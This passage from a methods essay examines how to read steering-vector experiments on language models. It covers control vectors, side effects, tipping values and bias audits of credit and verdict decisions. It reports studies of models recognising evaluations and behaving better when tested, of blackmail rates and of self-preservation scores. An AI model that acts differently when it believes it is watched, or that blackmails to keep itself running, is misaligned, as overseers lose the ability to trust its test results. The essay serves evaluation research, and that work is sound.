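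Neutral control vectors don't always have small effects. UK AISI (2026) repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to an AI-generated news report (Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*), vectors from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about where someone placed a book, changed the blackmail rate as much as the awareness vectors did. If the shift from the control vectors measures the direct effect, the corrected effect is about zero, and the experiment provides no evidence that recognition matters in GLM-5.

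Steering in both directions can also reveal side effects. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Qwen3-30B-Thinking lowered a self-preservation score from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and to 27.0% in the other. If the concept's effect reverses with the steering direction while the side effect stays the same, the side effect is the average of the two changes, −8.5 percentage points, and the concept accounts for only 2.3 points in either direction. The model's scores varied a lot, so this split is very rough.

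Researchers can also build a case in which they know that recognizing an evaluation affects the model's behavior. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering then made the model act as if it were deployed. This is a useful positive control for steering, but it doesn't show what else the same edit would change in a model like Sonnet 4.5.

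Results from later Claude models are mixed. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* notes that steering reduced that model's mentions of tests with little effect on misalignment, and that Anthropic steered only the middle layer. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of a later system card, reports that steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes UK AISI's warning that good results in its tests may not represent deployment, because the model might recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. When asked to compare pairs, the model distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 95% of the time. Steering has probably shown that recognising a test, or something close to it, affects some models' behaviour, but it hasn't shown that any of these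 models would behave equally well without that recognition.

### Does refusal follow from recognising harm?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, come closest to testing this claim. The instrument is a push along the harmfulness direction, the concept is the model's judgement that a request is harmful, and the behaviour is refusal. The model's answer to their appended question about harm roughly measures the first stage. A push along the refusal direction serves as a control because it mostly left that answer unchanged.

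To calculate a tipping value, a developer needs the refusal rate with and without the harmfulness push. To estimate the concept's effect, she also needs the share of prompts on which the model's judgement of harm changed, measured at the same strength and on the same prompts. Asking the model whether a prompt is harmful changes the prompt, so she should also read the judgement from activations in the runs where she counts refusals.

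The most likely direct effect is a push along the refusal direction, which she can test for fairly easily. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of c, steering by α along the harmfulness direction also pushes by cα along the refusal direction. She can apply that smaller push alone and count refusals. In the invented refusal experiment, suppose that α is 10 and c is 0.30, so the smaller push is 3, and that this push raises refusals by 0.12. The corrected effect is then (0.30 − 0.12)/0.50 = 0.36. If the smaller push raised refusals by the full 0.30, the experiment would provide no evidence that recognised harm affects refusals.

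This control would miss side effects outside the refusal direction, like those Lim and colleagues found for abstention. The circuit that Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors share might carry similar effects. Vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, may also matter, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measures how they change how often attacks on a model succeed.

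If the developer wants to use a harmfulness probe as an alarm, she needs to know whether the model would stop refusing dangerous requests if it failed to recognise them as harmful. To test this, she would have to lower the probe's reading on dangerous prompts, by erasure or patching, and show that the refusal rate falls. Steering upwards can't show this, because it doesn't change the reading on prompts that already read as harmful. If she counts garbled text as no refusal, it would contribute to the predicted fall, whereas in the upward experiment it works against the predicted increase.

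Anthropic suppressed refusal vectors in Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether refusal was hiding the model's knowledge of biology. Scores on two tasks didn't change significantly. To conclude from this that refusal wasn't hiding knowledge, we need an upper bound on how much it could have lowered the scores. For example, if the data allowed a gain of up to 5 points and the edit removed the tendency to refuse in only half of the runs where it existed, refusal could be lowering the score by as much as 10 points in those runs.

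### Does a protected attribute drive decisions?

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, audited language models on simulated criminal verdicts, credit scoring, college admissions and medical questions. For credit scoring, they used 1,000 applicant profiles with gender set to "unknown". They set each activation's component along a gender vector to a neutral value, then added λ times the vector, with λ going from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. They measured bias as the slope of a line fitted to the model's outputs across these values of λ.

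For Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of λ lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by 5.11 percentage points. Changing the profile's stated gender from male to female lowered it by 0.69 points. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the text-based test missed a substantial bias.

That conclusion depends on the first stage, which is how far the stated gender moves the model's reading of gender, and the audit doesn't measure this separately. The slope is a reduced-form effect per unit of intended change, while λ covers the full range of gender signal in the text that Cyberey and colleagues used to calibrate the vector. If stating "female" instead of "male" moved the model's reading by only 0.135 on this scale, the two results would agree, since 5.11 × 0.135 = 0.69. The model would then be sensitive to a strong gender signal but would barely detect gender in an ordinary profile. That sensitivity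 might matter little for applicants whose profiles contain no stronger cues.

Cyberey and colleagues partly address this by adding first names to the profiles. Across the models, a name's reading on the gender vector correlated with the share of people with that name who are female, at 0.70 to 0.82. With only the names most strongly tied to one gender, the female–male difference for Llama was −4.26 points, close to the steering slope. Adding names tied only slightly less strongly shrank it to −1.26, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change in gender. Some other property of the most extreme names may contribute. A ratio comparable to the one from steering would require the average reading for each group of names, which is missing.

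They also tested for side effects by calculating Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each of the other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed the largest indices by at most 0.01. This is good evidence that the edit didn't scramble the rest of the profile, but the test can't detect every direct effect. If steering lowered every applicant's predicted risk by 5 points for a reason unrelated to gender, the variances, and therefore the indices, would stay the same.

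The criminal-verdict results conflict more clearly. Cyberey and colleagues varied the defendant's race by stating it, by changing the dialect of a quoted sentence, and by steering with two race vectors. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants. The prompt columns are differences between groups in percentage points and the steering columns are slopes, so only their signs can be compared.

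| Model | Race stated | Dialect changed | Vector from dialects | Vector from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −7.78 | −0.29 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.35 | −1.88 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | −14.70 | 2.91 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues take the agreement between the two vectors as a sign that steering is more robust than changing prompts. But the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.84, so they may share side effects. The conflict with the stated-race results is more informative, because it means that either at least one method affects verdicts through something other than race, or "race" combines several concepts with different effects. Naming a race may trigger caution that the model learned in training, while a vector built from dialects may also carry informality. The data support the claim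 that something associated with race affects these verdicts, but not the claim that race has a single effect with a known sign.

### Uncertainty outside the intervals

Bounds on a direct effect don't cover variation between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's causal effect as a random variable because it depends on both the original input and the input used for the patch. They computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift, and found high variability between inputs of the same kind. They also resampled datasets 100 times, paraphrased prompts and varied the settings of the methods used to find circuits. Small changes often produced very different circuits, because faster approximations of the effects and the selection of connections amplified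 this variation.

Running more prompts narrows the interval for the average effect but doesn't reduce the spread of effects between prompts. In an invented example, steering raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.30 on average over 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.60 between prompts. The 95% interval for the average is 0.24 to 0.36. But if the effects follow a normal distribution, steering lowers the log-odds of refusal on about 31% of prompts. A developer who needs refusals on every dangerous request should report that share as well as the average.

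Researchers also often choose the vector, layer and strength that worked best. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic tuned the strengths to maximise visible effects without seriously degrading the text, and the 8–9% is the highest result among 14 vectors. If all 14 had a true rate of 4% and their results were independent, the highest would typically be 7% or 8% by chance. The vectors still seem to have some effect, because several raised the rate and no random vector did, but the 8–9% probably overstates the effect of the vector that produced it.

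*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested steering at six strengths and, as a partial remedy, corrected for the comparisons within each strength. At a strength of 4, the ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero in both directions, but neither effect was significant after the correction. A developer can also choose her edit on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another, much as Donnelly and colleagues used separate data to select layers and strengths for steering.

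An effect may also fail to transfer to new tasks or models. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits were significantly weaker in summaries and emails than on the original prompts. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering test awareness changed compliance with harmful requests, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of such effects vary across models. Effects can also differ between versions of the same model, as an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly than the final one.

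When a result doesn't transfer to a new setting, the first stage (the edit's effect on the concept) can help explain why. If the edit no longer moves the concept, the vector has failed, and the concept may still affect the behaviour. If the edit moves the concept as before but the behaviour no longer changes, the concept's effect or the edit's side effects must differ in the new setting.

### A template for one result

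Most of what Lin and Liu's disclosure norm requires for a steering result fits in a short table. The entries below use the credit-scoring audit of Llama-3.1-8B. The tolerance of 1 percentage point per unit of λ is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Represented gender changes predicted credit risk by more than 1 point |
| Edit | Sets the reading along a gender vector to values from −1 to 1; layer chosen on separate validation text |
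| First stage | Missing: a separate gender probe at a later layer, read at each λ |
| Reduced form | −5.11 points per unit of λ, to report with an interval from resampled applicants |
| Controls | A second gender vector gives −4.82; Sobol indices change by at most 0.01; the main results include no random vectors |
| Likeliest direct effect | Traits in the stereotyped text used to build the vector; direction unknown |
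| Tipping value | 5.11 points for any effect; 4.11 points for an effect above the tolerance |
| Selection and transfer | Negative slopes in all four models tested, from −1.17 to −5.11 |

The tipping values assume that λ equals the change in represented gender. If the edit moved represented gender only half as far, the tipping value for any effect would still be 5.11, but the one for an effect above the tolerance would rise to 5.11 − 0.5 = 4.61. The developer can therefore judge whether gender has any effect without the first stage, but needs it to judge whether the effect is too large.

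Side effects of 4 or 5 points are plausible. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 points at one strength and by 7.81 at a higher one. The steering vector had a much larger effect, but its measured size depended on the baseline. At the lower strength, steering upward raised the behaviour by 23.70 points relative to the random direction and by 17.12 relative to no steering. The table should therefore report the shift each control produced, not just whether the steering vector had a larger effect.

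The analysis should also say what each control can detect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions. They scaled each one to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The steering vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23, more than any random direction did. But like Srivastav's random vectors, these directions were nearly at right angles to the steering vector, so comparing against them does not detect side effects specific to that vector.

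Luo and colleagues also built 320 control vectors from the same prompt pairs after randomly reversing some pairs. Four had a larger effect than the original vector, but all four had cosine similarities of at least 0.80 with it, so they were not free of the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely such controls align with the steering vector. They also check sensitivity to the assumed randomisation of the pairs, though not to exclusion. Three other steering results passed their full test, but none remained robust when they allowed a small departure from randomisation.

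If an auditor instead wants to certify that gender doesn't matter, the tipping value depends on how far the result lies below the tolerance. Suppose another model has a slope of −0.40 and λ again equals the change in represented gender. A side effect of just over +0.60 points per unit could then hide a gender effect beyond the tolerance of 1 point. The auditor would need much more precise controls to certify this model than to show a bias of 5 points.
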